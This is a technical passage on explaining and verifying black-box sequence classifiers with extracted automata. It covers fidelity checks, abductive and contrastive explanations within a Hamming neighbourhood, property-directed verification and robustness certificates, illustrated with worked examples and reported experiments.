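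### Checks that a reviewer should ask for

A single fidelity score can hide all of this, so a reviewer should ask for the score at each distance from the source. For the 20-token sentence with five substitutes per position, the analyst can query all 100 neighbours at distance 1 and draw a separate sample at distance 2.

The score for each class also matters. Within Hamming distance 2, the modulo automaton agrees with the black box on nine of the ten sequences that the black box accepts but only three of the six that it rejects. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other, and the report should include its overall score as a baseline.

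The reviewer should also ask for a plot of fidelity against the number of states. For the 16 sequences within Hamming distance 2, the best possible DFA labels 10 correctly with one state, 11 with two, 15 with three and 16 with four. The third state corrects four more sequences and the fourth only one, so a reader who wants a short explanation might reasonably stop at three. If each new state keeps correcting only one or two training sequences, the DFA is probably memorising them. If fidelity on fresh samples also stops rising, that confirms it.

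Poyiadzi and colleagues studied this trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage (the size of the region), though not with automata. They drew 2,000 points evenly from spheres of different radii around one input and measured each surrogate's fidelity separately for each class. On a toy data set shaped like two half-moons, the fidelity of logistic regression rose as the radius shrank, then levelled off. On another toy data set, decision trees with no size limit had good fidelity at every radius and became simpler as the radius shrank. On diabetes data, they varied the number of features in a linear model and found that smaller radii generally gave higher accuracy.

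These results support trying several radii instead of relying on one. They are weaker evidence that a smaller neighbourhood will give a smaller DFA, because they come from numeric inputs and surrogates without states. Ghosh and Neider's DFAs stayed large even in a restricted region.

The analyst should refit the automaton on new samples to see whether it stays the same. For each radius, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates, each to a new draw of 200 points, and plotted the average and spread of the surrogates' scores and weights. The scores varied slightly more at larger radii.

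Repeated extractions from the same model can produce different automata, even when they all agree closely with it. Mayr ran the extraction 20 times on the LSTM with the 43% error rate and got six different DFAs, with 11 to 13 states, although their measured disagreement with the LSTM was below 5%. The DFAs differed because the random test samples gave L* different counterexamples.

Two DFAs are easy to compare, although they have no weights to average. A standard algorithm reduces each to its smallest form, and the two accept the same language exactly when these forms are identical apart from state names. Differences outside the neighbourhood don't matter for the explanation, so the analyst should first intersect each DFA with the one that recognises the neighbourhood. If the results still differ, the two DFAs classify at least one neighbour differently.

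## Reading an explanation off the automaton

A reader can check an automaton's run by hand, but the run lists a state for every symbol, so it doesn't show which symbols the verdict depended on.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues give the example of a DFA that accepts bbbbb. The first two b's take it to an accepting state, and it stays there for the rest of the word. Those two letters guarantee acceptance, but so does the third letter alone, because this DFA accepts every five-letter word with a b in third place. A reader who looked only at the run of bbbbb would conclude that the first two letters are the reason and miss the third, because seeing that it is sufficient requires knowing what happens to all the other words with a b there.

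The size of a DFA is also a poor guide to how hard its decisions are to explain. A DFA needs more than a million states to recognise sequences whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1, but that one position explains the decision for any sequence of at least 20 symbols. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove the general version, in which the DFA needs 2ⁿ states for the nth symbol from the end and a single position is still enough to explain a decision. An analyst who only wants to know which positions mattered can therefore use a larger DFA than an analyst who wants to read the DFA itself.

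### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose the automaton accepts a source sequence w of length n. Two kinds of explanation are useful, and each is a set of positions in w:

- An *abductive explanation* is a set S such that the automaton accepts every sequence of length n that has the same symbols as w at the positions in S. No position can be removed from S without losing this guarantee.
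- A *contrastive explanation* is a set Y such that the automaton rejects some sequence that differs from w only at positions in Y. No proper subset of Y is enough.

An abductive explanation gives the reason a source was accepted, and a contrastive explanation gives the changes that would get it rejected. For a rejected source, acceptance and rejection are swapped.

The number of changes needed to reverse a verdict is not a substitute for an abductive explanation. Take a DFA that accepts any sequence containing ten a's in a row, and a source of 20 b's. Ten letters have to change before the DFA accepts, but keeping the b's at positions 10 and 20 is enough to guarantee rejection, because no gap then has room for ten a's. (Cuartas Granada and colleagues use this example too, but their formula gives positions 1 and 10, which is a slip, since the last ten letters could then all become a's.)

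Both definitions keep the string's length fixed. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also allow a free position to hold any string, including the empty one, which can change the explanation completely. In the running example, replacing any single letter of aabab with bbbbb makes the black box reject the string, so the only abductive explanation would be all five positions.

### Freeing one position at a time

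To find an abductive explanation, start with every position kept, then go through the positions in any order:

1. Free the next position, so that it may hold any symbol.
2. Test whether the automaton still accepts every sequence that matches w at the kept positions.
3. If it does, leave the position free. Otherwise, keep it again.

The positions still kept at the end form an abductive explanation. The test in step 2 is a language inclusion test, which doesn't require listing the sequences. The program tracks the set of states the automaton could be in. At a kept position, it follows the transition on the symbol from w out of each state in the set, and at a free position, it follows the transitions on every symbol of the alphabet. The test succeeds if the final set contains only accepting states.

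With m states, each test takes at most |Σ|·m·n steps, and there are n tests, so the total is O(|Σ|mn²). For a ten-state DFA, a text of 20 tokens and an alphabet of 120 tokens, that is about 480,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer and requires no queries to the black box. Finding a contrastive explanation takes the same amount of work. The program starts with every position free and fixes each one in turn if a rejection remains possible.

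On aabab, the threshold automaton, which accepts sequences with fewer than three b's, gives these results (a question mark is a free position):

| Pattern tested | Possible number of b's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ?abab | 2 or 3 | keep position 1 |
| a?bab | 2 or 3 | keep position 2 |
| aa?ab | 1 or 2 | free position 3 |
| aa??b | 1 to 3 | keep position 4 |
| aa?a? | 0 to 2 | free position 5 |

The explanation is positions 1, 2 and 4, which contain the three a's. It also holds for the black box, because a five-letter sequence with three a's always has more a's than b's.

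The modulo automaton, which rejects when the number of b's is a multiple of three, gives the same results until the last row. There, aa?a? includes aaaaa, which has no b's, so the automaton rejects it and position 5 has to stay. The explanation becomes positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the program tests the positions from right to left instead, it frees position 5 first and then has to keep position 3, so it returns 1, 2, 3 and 4. A user who sees only one of these answers would believe that a particular b helped to get aabab accepted, but neither did. The two answers differ only because the positions were tested in a different order.

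### Finding every explanation

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Every abductive explanation contains at least one position from each contrastive explanation, since otherwise the decision could be reversed without changing any of the kept positions. The abductive explanations are the minimal sets that share a position with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. Logicians call this *minimal hitting set duality*. It implies, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states for classifiers in general, that a position belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one.

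Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the duality to find all explanations. For the modulo automaton, their procedure works like this:

1. Test each position alone. Changing position 1, 2 or 4 can reverse the verdict, so {1}, {2} and {4} are contrastive explanations.
2. Propose the smallest set that overlaps with all of them, {1, 2, 4}. The inclusion test fails because of aaaaa.
3. Look for a contrastive explanation among the free positions, 3 and 5. Neither is enough alone, so the new one is {3, 5}.
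4. Propose sets that also overlap with {3, 5}. Both {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4, 5} pass the test, and no others remain.

For the threshold automaton, {1, 2, 4} passes at step 2 and the search ends there.

Once the program has found all the abductive explanations, it can score each position by the share of explanations that contain it. For the modulo automaton, positions 1, 2 and 4 score 1, and positions 3 and 5 score 0.5. This *formal feature attribution* no longer depends on the order of the tests, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues call it unbiased.

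The scores still need careful reading, because a position can score low even when it explains the decision by itself. In one of their examples, the DFA checks whether a path of 13 moves gets through a maze, and a rejected path has eight abductive explanations. The last move is an explanation by itself, because every 13-move path that ends with a step to the right fails. Yet it gets one of the lowest scores, 0.125, because it appears in only one of the eight explanations. Move 11 gets the highest score, 0.625, although it explains the rejection only in combination with other moves. Which move to pick therefore depends on whether the reader wants the shortest explanation or the position that appears in the most explanations.

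### How well the search scales

There may be exponentially many explanations. If 13 separate pairs of positions are each a contrastive explanation, an abductive explanation must include one position from every pair, and there are 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to choose them.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested the full search with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. The problems included 810 DNA sequences of up to 2,000 letters, random patterns in words of up to 1,000 symbols, and 861 mazes. They also used 98 rules for detecting malicious network traffic, combined into a nondeterministic automaton (one that may have several next states for the same symbol) with 30,590 states. The other automata had 10 to 2,500 states. The completed searches took 19 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the algorithm variant, and found an average of 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations.

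These averages exclude failed searches. About 1,000 maze problems reached the time limit, as did many searches on long words that the random patterns rejected. Those long-word searches had each found about 52,000 abductive explanations, on average, when time ran out. A local explanation usually involves a few states and a few dozen symbols, so computing time should rarely be a problem.

The abductive explanations contained 11 positions on average, which is a lot to take in. Cuartas Granada and colleagues measured only speed and did not test whether the explanations mean anything to readers.

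### Asking only about the neighbourhood

The inclusion test for the modulo automaton failed because of aaaaa, which is two changes away from aabab. The analyst had fitted the automaton only to sequences within one change of aabab, so its output for aaaaa was an extrapolation, and the explanation depended on that output.

The solution is to restrict the test to the neighbourhood. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines abductive and contrastive explanations that consider only inputs within a chosen distance of the source, and proves that the duality still holds. The distance can be Hamming distance. In the paper's example, a classifier accepts three numbers if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Without a limit on distance, all three numbers must be fixed to guarantee the verdict. If the changes to the numbers may total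 at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough.

They apply this to neural networks with robustness tools, which search for a small change to the input that alters the output. Proving that no such change exists generally requires the network's weights, so the method doesn't transfer to a black box. With a DFA, the same check needs only a small addition to the inclusion test. The program records the number of changes so far alongside each possible state and drops any combination whose count exceeds the radius. This is the same as running the DFA in parallel with the automaton that recognises the neighbourhood.

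With radius 1, the pattern aa?a? covers only aabab, aaaab and aabaa. Both automata accept all three, so both now give the same explanation:

| Automaton | Contrastive, any five-letter sequence | Abductive, any five-letter sequence | Abductive, within radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | {1}, {2}, {4} | {1, 2, 4} | {1, 2, 4} |
| Modulo | {1}, {2}, {4}, {3, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 4} |

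This agreement holds because a restricted explanation depends only on the labels inside the ball. Every automaton that matches the black box on the whole ball must therefore give the same explanation, which is also correct for the black box. With Hamming distance, a contrastive explanation with k positions needs exactly k changes, because if fewer were enough, a smaller set of positions would do. Radius r therefore keeps the contrastive explanations with at most r positions and removes the rest, in this case {3, 5}.

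The rule also shows that the automaton is unnecessary at radius 1, where the explanation is just the list of positions at which a single substitution reverses the label. For a text of 20 tokens with five substitutes per position, 100 queries to the black box would produce this list. At radius 3, the ball around the same text contains 147,351 sequences, and fitting a DFA to a sample of them could take far fewer queries than testing them all.

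The radius of the questions should not exceed the radius at which the analyst measured fidelity. At radius 2, where its fidelity is much lower, the modulo automaton again gives its two misleading explanations. If the radius is too small to reach a sequence with the other label, the abductive explanation is the empty set. For the source aaaab, this happens at radius 1, while at radius 2 any three of the four a's form an explanation.

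If fidelity inside the ball is high but not perfect, the explanation can be wrong. The analyst can check a contrastive explanation with one query that tests whether the black box rejects the changed sequence. An abductive explanation covers many sequences, so the analyst has to test a fresh sample of those that keep the listed positions.

### Weights, rules and formulas

Linear weights, as in LIME, are preferable to a DFA when the words act more or less independently and the reader wants to know how strong each effect is. Feature attribution from a DFA also produces numbers, but they come from counting explanations and don't measure how much a word changes the classifier's probability.

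*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) comes closest to an abductive explanation. It searches for a rule that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when the rest of the input changes. For aabab, suppose positions 1 and 2 are fixed and each of the other letters is equally likely to be a or b. The black box accepts unless those three letters are all b, so the rule is right 7/8 of the time. With a precision target of 85%, Anchors could stop there and leave out position 4, which an abductive explanation has to include.

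A rule that allows exceptions can be shorter, and Anchors tests its rules on the black box itself, so a surrogate's mistakes can't affect them. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a theoretical analysis of Anchors on text, found that Anchors gives meaningful results for simple if-then rules and linear models. There is little reason to fit an automaton instead of using Anchors for a single decision where order doesn't matter.

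For order, REX extends both methods with statements about position. Besides comparing two words, it can refer to the place of one. A classifier labelled "He could solve only the problem" negative, and REX's explanation was that "only" occurs in second place or later. In the version of the paper published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Liu and Zhang tested five sentiment classifiers, including BERT and Llama 2, and a detector of heart-signal anomalies. Averaged over the six models:

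| Measure | Without REX | With REX |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors, share of inputs covered | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| LIME, agreement with the model | 58% | 74% |
| KernelSHAP, agreement with the model | 60% | 75% |

The precision of Anchors hardly changed. The plain linear explanations agreed with the models' yes/no labels 58% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin, so they described these models poorly. With REX, the linear explanations were still wrong on a quarter of the perturbed inputs.

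Liu and Zhang also ran a user study, which the work on automata lacks. They showed 19 computer science students explanations of five decisions by an LSTM and asked them to predict its output on ten new sentences for each. With REX's rules, the students made a prediction in 69% of cases and were right in 87% of those. With ordinary Anchors rules, the figures were 44% and 48%. For one of the five decisions, the ordinary rule misled the students, and only 18% of their predictions were right. In the user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, Anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour more precisely than linear explanations did. Anchors may have done worse here partly because Liu and Zhang generated the test sentences with REX's own perturbations. These swap words, so word order probably mattered more than it would in ordinary text.

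REX is a good choice when the relevant pattern involves one or two words and the reader wants a short rule. In the sentiment experiments, it was limited to words within five places of each other. A DFA is better suited to patterns with three or more parts, or with parts that are far apart.

Temporal logic can express such patterns too, often more readably. Ghosh and Neider's system, LEXR, searches for the shortest formula that fits the labels. The threshold automaton's rule can be written as

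¬F(b ∧ X F(b ∧ X F b))

where F means "eventually", X means "next", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words, no b has a second b somewhere after it and a third b after that. Temporal logic can't express the modulo automaton's rule for sequences of every length, because it can't count in cycles. For aabab this would have been an advantage, but it rules out an exact formula for a black box that really does count in cycles.

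Formulas can also be hard to find. Ghosh and Neider tried LEXR on 12 regions for a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses. It found fully accurate formulas of size eight or less for nine regions, but timed out on the other three, where its accuracy averaged 54%. On another network, which accepted sequences containing "ab", LEXR timed out for the region "contains a c" and reached only 57% accuracy. The DFAs for that region were 99% accurate but had 44 states on average.

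A short formula is better for stating the rule for a whole region in words, while a DFA is better for running many further queries on the surrogate, because the algorithms for answering them are fast. Some compact descriptions lack this advantage. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that finding even one abductive explanation is PSPACE-hard if the language is given as a regular expression and free positions may hold strings of any length, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. An analyst can also use both a formula and a DFA, since programs can translate a temporal formula into a DFA, as Ghosh and Neider's program did for testing.

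### Outputs and internal processes

Surrogates are often criticised for describing what a model outputs, not how it arrives at the output. The criticism is correct, and Ghosh and Neider say explicitly that they explain only a network's input-output behaviour. A program could implement the rule "more a's than b's" by keeping a running count, by sorting the letters and looking at the middle one, or, for short inputs, by looking up the answer in a table. If all three give the same labels, no set of queries can distinguish them, and an analyst who fits a DFA to those labels will get the same DFA each time.

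How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim "the black box accepts every five-letter sequence with a's at positions 1, 2 and 4" is about outputs, so outputs alone can confirm or refute it. The same is true of "changing the first a to b would have reversed the decision", which is also a causal claim, since the analyst can make the change and observe the result. Someone who wants to contest a decision or predict the next one usually needs claims of this kind.

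"The black box counts the b's" is a claim about the model's mechanism. The threshold automaton counts the b's and is right about every five-letter sequence, but the black box in the example compares two letters. So a surrogate's states are not evidence that the model has matching internal states. To support such a claim, a researcher has to examine or alter the model's internals, for example by changing a hidden value and observing whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

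The black box's outputs put some limits on what its internals can be. It accepts aabab and rejects babab, which differ only in the first letter. If it is a deterministic recurrent network that reads each letter once, its hidden state after "a" must differ from its hidden state after "b", because the same four letters follow and the labels differ. This shows that the network stores some information about the first letter, but not in what form. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a transformer, because it can still read the first letter when it reaches the last.

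## Checking conditions on the model's outputs

An analyst may also want to know whether the model follows some rule near the source sequence, whatever the reason for its original decision. For example, a company that filters comments might require the filter to reject every variant of a comment that contains a certain slur. The analyst can check such a rule with a routine calculation on the fitted automaton, and queries the black box only to confirm the result.

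### Writing a condition as an automaton

Many conditions require the model to give a particular label to every neighbour of a certain kind. An example is "the model rejects every neighbour that contains X", where X is some symbol. A DFA with two states recognises the sequences that contain X. It moves from its start state to an accepting state when it reads X, and stays there. The neighbours that violate the condition are those that both this DFA and the model accept.

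If a condition requires the model to accept certain neighbours, its violations are those that the model rejects. Swapping the surrogate's accepting and rejecting states gives a DFA that accepts the sequences the surrogate rejects, so the same method works in both cases.

A condition can be much simpler than the model's task. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that should recognise valid XML documents. No DFA can do this, because XML tags can be nested to any depth. But a DFA can check the weaker condition that every opening tag has a closing tag with the same name somewhere after it.

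Other conditions, such as "replacing *he* with *she* throughout never changes the label", compare the labels of two sequences. We can check this one by running two copies of the surrogate on the same sequence. Whenever the next word is "he", the second copy follows its transition for "she", so it ends in the state that the altered sequence would lead to. The condition fails if any sequence leaves one copy in an accepting state and the other in a rejecting one. For a surrogate with ten states, there are at most 100 pairs of states to check.

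If the condition concerns a single replacement, the program also records whether it has made the replacement yet, and at every "he" it tries both replacing the word and leaving it unchanged. The sequences with and without the replacement must both lie in the neighbourhood, so the program counts each one's changes from the source separately.

### Searching for a violation

The check combines three automata: the one that recognises the neighbourhood, the surrogate, and the DFA for the condition.

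1. Run all three in parallel. A state of the combined automaton is a triple with one state from each, and every symbol moves all three at once.
2. Mark a triple as a violation if the sequence is in the neighbourhood, the condition applies to it, and the surrogate gives it the forbidden label.
3. Search outwards from the start for a marked triple. If there is none within reach, the surrogate satisfies the condition on the whole neighbourhood. Otherwise, the symbols along the path spell out a violation.

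The third step is an emptiness test, which checks whether the combined automaton accepts any sequence. No algorithm can decide this for every recurrent network, but for a DFA the test takes time proportional to the number of transitions. With 20 tokens, a radius of 2, a ten-state surrogate and a two-state condition, there are at most 64 × 10 × 2 = 1,280 triples of states, regardless of vocabulary size.

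In the running example, suppose the analyst fitted the modulo automaton to the six sequences within distance 1 of aabab and now wants to check a condition at radius 2: "the model accepts every neighbour that keeps the a's at positions 1, 2 and 4". Four neighbours keep those letters:

| Neighbour | Changes from aabab | Number of b's | Final state of the modulo automaton | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
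| aabab | 0 | 2 | 2 | accept |
| aaaab | 1 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| aabaa | 1 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| aaaaa | 2 | 0 | 0 | reject |

The search therefore finds one violation, aaaaa.

### Replaying the violation on the model

The next step is to replay the violation by running the black box on it. The black box accepts aaaaa, so this is a spurious counterexample, meaning that the surrogate breaks the condition on that string but the black box doesn't. If the black box had rejected aaaaa, the violation would have been real, and anyone could have confirmed it with a single query, without trusting the surrogate.

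A spurious counterexample is still useful because it is a sequence that the surrogate gets wrong. The analyst adds it to the sample with its correct label, fits a new automaton and repeats the search. Two of the three-state automata from the section on fitting agree with all seven labels: the L* counter, and the automaton that accepts a sequence when every b comes directly after an a. Both satisfy the condition, so the second search finds no counterexample with either. In general, several rounds may be necessary.

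Replay can't detect a violation that the surrogate doesn't reproduce. Suppose the analyst uses the original modulo automaton to check that the model accepts every neighbour with only one a. The three such neighbours within radius 2 are bbbab, babbb and abbbb. Each has four b's, which leave the modulo automaton in state 1, so it accepts all three. The search therefore finds no violation to replay, even though the black box rejects all three sequences.

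Here, the refinement after the first condition would have solved the problem, because both new automata reject these sequences. But this was luck, since refining on a spurious counterexample to one condition doesn't necessarily correct the errors that matter for another.

### A bound on missed violations

The fidelity of the surrogate limits how many violations it can hide. Let C be the set of neighbours that the condition concerns and ℓ the label it requires. Suppose the search finds no violation, so the surrogate A gives the label ℓ to every sequence in C. If the black box f violates the condition on some z in C, then

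f(z) ≠ ℓ = A(z)

so f and A disagree on z. Every violation by the black box is therefore a disagreement, and the probability of drawing a violation is at most the probability of drawing a disagreement. If the PAC test has shown with confidence 1 − δ that the disagreement rate is at most ε, then with the same confidence the model violates the condition with probability at most ε.

The modulo automaton disagrees with the black box on 4 of the 16 neighbours within radius 2, or 25%. The three missed violations are 18.75% of the neighbours, which is within the bound. The perfect score at radius 1 does not support a bound here, because the condition covers radius 2.

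Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this bound. They also prove that false alarms, the sequences on which the surrogate breaks the condition but the model satisfies it, have a total probability of at most ε. Any single alarm may still be false, because these sequences may include every violation found on the surrogate.

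The bound is weak for conditions that concern few neighbours. For example, in the ball of 4,851 sequences around a text of 20 tokens, only 96 contain a particular substitute at a particular position (one with no other change, and 19 × 5 with one other change). These are 2% of the ball, so if ε is 5%, the model could violate a condition about that substitute on all 96 without exceeding the bound. It is better to check such a condition by querying the model on all 96.

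Some conditions apply to a pair of sequences, an original and an altered version. If the surrogate satisfies such a condition on a pair, the model can violate it only by disagreeing with the surrogate on at least one of the two sequences. The rate of such violations is therefore at most the sum of the disagreement rates on the original and altered sequences. The altered sequences can have a different distribution, so the disagreement rate on them needs a separate test.

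### Why not sample the model directly?

An analyst could get the same bound without an automaton by checking the condition directly on the model. For ε = 5% and 95% confidence, this takes 59 random neighbours, as many as a fidelity test that finds no disagreements. The direct check is simpler, and the analyst can draw all 59 samples from the neighbours that the condition concerns. Conditions on pairs can be checked the same way, using 59 pairs and 118 queries. The bound alone therefore doesn't justify fitting an automaton when there is only one condition to check.

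The automaton has a small advantage when there are many conditions to check. One fidelity test covers every condition that the automaton satisfies, including those that the analyst thinks of later. With direct sampling, the analyst can check many conditions on the same sample, but each one adds another chance of a misleading result. To keep 95% confidence for 1,000 conditions together, the analyst has to fix the list in advance and increase the sample from 59 to 194. Fitting the automaton may well take more than those 135 extra queries.

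The main advantage of an automaton is that the search covers every neighbour. If the model violates the condition on exactly one of the 4,851 sequences, 59 random draws will include that sequence only about 1.2% of the time. A search of the automaton is certain to find it if the automaton gives it the same wrong label, but that is likely only if the violation follows a pattern the automaton has learned from other sequences. Whether the search beats sampling in practice therefore depends on how systematic the model's errors are.

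### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested a method that checks a condition on recurrent networks while L* is still learning. The condition is given as a DFA that describes which sequences the network is allowed to accept.

1. L* queries the network and proposes an automaton.
2. The program searches for a sequence that the proposed automaton accepts but the condition forbids.
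3. If it finds one, it runs the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it, the violation is real and the program stops. Otherwise, L* receives it as a counterexample.
4. If step 2 finds nothing, the program draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If there is one, L* receives it. If not, the program reports that the condition holds, with a PAC guarantee.

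The test in the last step checks only for sequences that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. The automaton can wrongly accept sequences that the network rejects, because those can't be forbidden acceptances by the network. The program can therefore stop with a smaller and cruder automaton than a full extraction would produce.

The researchers generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five letters and trained an LSTM on each. They then derived 138 conditions from the DFAs by making some of the rejecting states accepting. Each method had ten minutes per condition:

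| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the network directly | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extracting a DFA, then checking it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method found more than three times as many violations as the method that extracts the automaton first, and its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319.

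The comparison with direct sampling is less clear, because direct sampling found violations for 13 more conditions but took longer. Part of the extra time probably comes from how the program decided when to stop. With ε and the allowed error probability both at 0.05%, its formula required about 16.6 million samples before it could report that a condition held, although about 15,200 samples without a violation would have justified the same claim. If the 16 runs that found nothing all reached the ten-minute limit, they account for about 70 seconds of the 92-second average.

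Direct sampling also did nearly as well on a more realistic task. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, such as those along which an infection could spread, using records of who met whom in schools, hospitals and other places. The condition was that a network should accept a chain only if each person had met the next. Both methods found a violation in every network in about half a second on average. The property-directed method needed only two-state automata, and the violations it found were all chains of two people. Those found by direct sampling were chains of two to seven people in six networks and a chain of 71 people in the seventh.

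Short violations are easier to understand, but every sequence in a Hamming ball has the same length as the source. For a local explanation, the equivalent would be to find the violation with the fewest changes from the source.

The automaton can also show that a violation is part of a pattern. In one case, a network wrongly accepted abcee. Reading abce returned the extracted automaton to its start state, so the researchers repeated those four letters up to 100 times before the final e. The network wrongly accepted all of these sequences. A program that automated this test found similar patterns for 81 of the 109 violations. Most of the longer sequences would lie outside a local neighbourhood, but the method can help find the same fault elsewhere.

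### Property-directed checks around one sequence

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also applied their property-directed method to the neighbourhood of a single sequence, which is closer to explaining one decision. They used sequences of 50 to 500 letters and tested whether up to five changes could alter the network's label. On two simple languages, their method took 15.7 seconds on average. Sampling the neighbourhood directly took 24.0 seconds, and building an automaton for the neighbourhood and sampling from that took 32.5 seconds.

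These figures measure only how quickly each method confirms that a network is robust. For the languages and distances tested, no permitted change could alter the correct label, and every method reported that every network was robust. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better at finding a violation near a given sequence.

Their definition of robustness is also too weak for this purpose. It requires the mislabelled neighbours to have a total probability below ε, here 1%, but that probability is taken over random sequences of every length, not over random neighbours. A ball of radius 5 around a 50-letter sequence over two letters contains about 2.4 million sequences, roughly two billionths of all sequences of that length, so a network could mislabel every neighbour and still count as robust. A local check has to draw its random tests from the neighbourhood and measure the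 error rate there.

### Learning the violations themselves

Mayr and colleagues avoid false alarms by having L* learn the set of violating sequences instead of the model. The program answers "yes" to a query only if the network accepts the sequence, the condition forbids it and, for a local check, the sequence lies in the neighbourhood.

If the final automaton accepts nothing and has passed the PAC test, the network violates the condition with probability at most ε. If the automaton accepts anything, the network has certainly violated the condition, because L* creates an accepting state only after receiving a "yes" for some sequence. The analyst can look up that sequence in the observation table. Other sequences that the automaton accepts may be wrong guesses, so the analyst has to replay them before relying on them.

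The condition can be any program or even another network, not just a DFA, because it only has to be evaluated on one sequence at a time. Mayr and colleagues used this to compare two networks that had both passed a check that they accepted only sequences from the same language. The automaton for their disagreements was not empty, and one network turned out to reject the empty sequence. The condition about "he" and "she" can be checked in the same way. The program makes two queries and returns "yes" when the black box gives the original and the altered sentence different labels.

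A surrogate can violate a condition in cases where the network does not. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on sequences of actions from a car's cruise control, and it reached 99.91% accuracy. They then checked whether braking occurs only after the car has accelerated, with no other braking in between. When they extracted automata from the network first and checked those, five violated the condition, but the network rejected every counterexample. They generated two million more sequences for each of the five and still found no real violation. Learning the violations directly took less than a second and also found none.

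This success came more from sampling than from automata learning. If L* has found no violation, the first automaton it proposes accepts nothing, and the PAC test compares that automaton with the network on random sequences. If the test finds no violation either, the procedure ends, having done little more than sample the network directly.

It can also miss violations for the same reason. Mayr and colleagues trained another network on sequences with two kinds of brackets, and it labelled 99.6% of the validation sequences correctly. At the loosest setting, only one of the five runs found a violation. The reported times and sample sizes imply that the other four passed the first test and stopped within about a hundredth of a second. These misses are consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations with a probability of up to ε, here 0.5%.

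The automaton becomes more useful once L* has found a violation, because it can show when the fault occurs. Mayr and colleagues studied a network trained on the actions of visitors to an online shop, and deliberately included faulty sequences in its training data. One condition was that customers can't make a purchase with an empty shopping cart. L* found the first violation within four seconds on average at every setting. The resulting automaton showed that the network accepted such a purchase whenever the customer had opened a session and looked at the list of products. This pattern would have been harder to see in a list of separate violations.

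However, learning the automaton for this condition took between 103 and 191 seconds on average, depending on the setting, while extracting an automaton for the network itself took between 8 and 36 seconds. The violations can have a more complicated structure than the model's ordinary behaviour. But for a network that classified DNA sequences, the direct check finished in a reasonable time and the extraction did not.

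### Numeric sequences and the cheapest change

For a sequence of prices or sensor readings, a DFA would need a separate symbol for every possible number. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* instead uses register automata, which can store numbers. The condition it checks is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

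The check looks for the cheapest change that reverses the automaton's label. For an ordinary DFA and Hamming distance, it works as follows:

1. Draw a point for every pair of a position in the source and a state of the DFA.
2. Draw an arrow for every possible symbol at the next position. It costs 0 if the symbol is the source's own and 1 if it is a substitute.
3. Find the cheapest path from the start to a final state with the opposite label. Its cost is the smallest number of changes that reverses the label, and its symbols spell out the changed sequence.

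For aabab and the modulo automaton, the path with the fewest changes needs one change and leads to babab, abbab or aabbb, which the black box also rejects. If every path needs more changes than the radius allows, the automaton gives every neighbour the same label as the source. This search also solves the problem of finding the violation with the fewest changes.

When the sequence contains numbers, each position has infinitely many possible substitutes, but the program has to consider only a few. A register automaton only compares numbers, and the size of a change is proportional to how far each value moves. The smallest change therefore moves values onto, or just past, a number they may be compared with, such as another value in the sequence or a constant in the automaton. The program draws a point for each combination of state and register contents and again finds the shortest path. Its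 running time is polynomial for a fixed number of registers but grows exponentially with that number.

In one of the paper's examples, an automaton accepts a series of prices if each high is above the previous high and each low is above the previous low. It accepts 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8, whose highs are 5 and 9 and whose lows are −1, 3 and 6. Suppose only the final price may change. If it falls below 6, 6 is no longer a low, and the most recent low is 3. The automaton rejects the series once the final price falls to 3, so the smallest change that causes a rejection is a drop of 5.

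### What the robustness certificate covers

Hong and colleagues combine this check with learning. The program draws random sequences and compares the labels that the network and the automaton give them. When the labels agree, it looks for a neighbouring sequence that the automaton labels the opposite way, and runs the network on any it finds. If the network's label changes too, the pair of sequences proves that the network is not robust at the original sequence. If the network's label stays the same, the neighbour is a spurious counterexample and the learner refines the automaton.

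When the program finds neither kind of counterexample and few enough disagreements, it accepts the automaton as a certificate that the network is robust. The paper's theorem guarantees less than that. If n random sequences produce no counterexample, then with confidence 1 − η, at most a share 1 − η^(1/n) of all sequences get the same label from the automaton and the network but have a neighbour with the opposite label. For 600 sequences and 95% confidence, this share is 0.5%.

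The theorem concerns changes in the automaton's label. The program runs the network on the sampled sequence and on any counterexample from the automaton, but not on the other neighbours. The check therefore can't detect a neighbour where the network's label changes but the automaton's doesn't.

The experiments seem to include two such failures. Hong and colleagues tested LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages with four measures of distance, which makes 144 cases. They ran every case with three methods of learning the automaton:

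| Learning method | Reported robust | Shown not to be robust | No result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint solver | 34 | 102 | 8 | 80 hours |
| Local search | 32 | 104 | 8 | 37 hours |
| Active learning, similar to L* | 19 | 73 | 52 | 15 hours |

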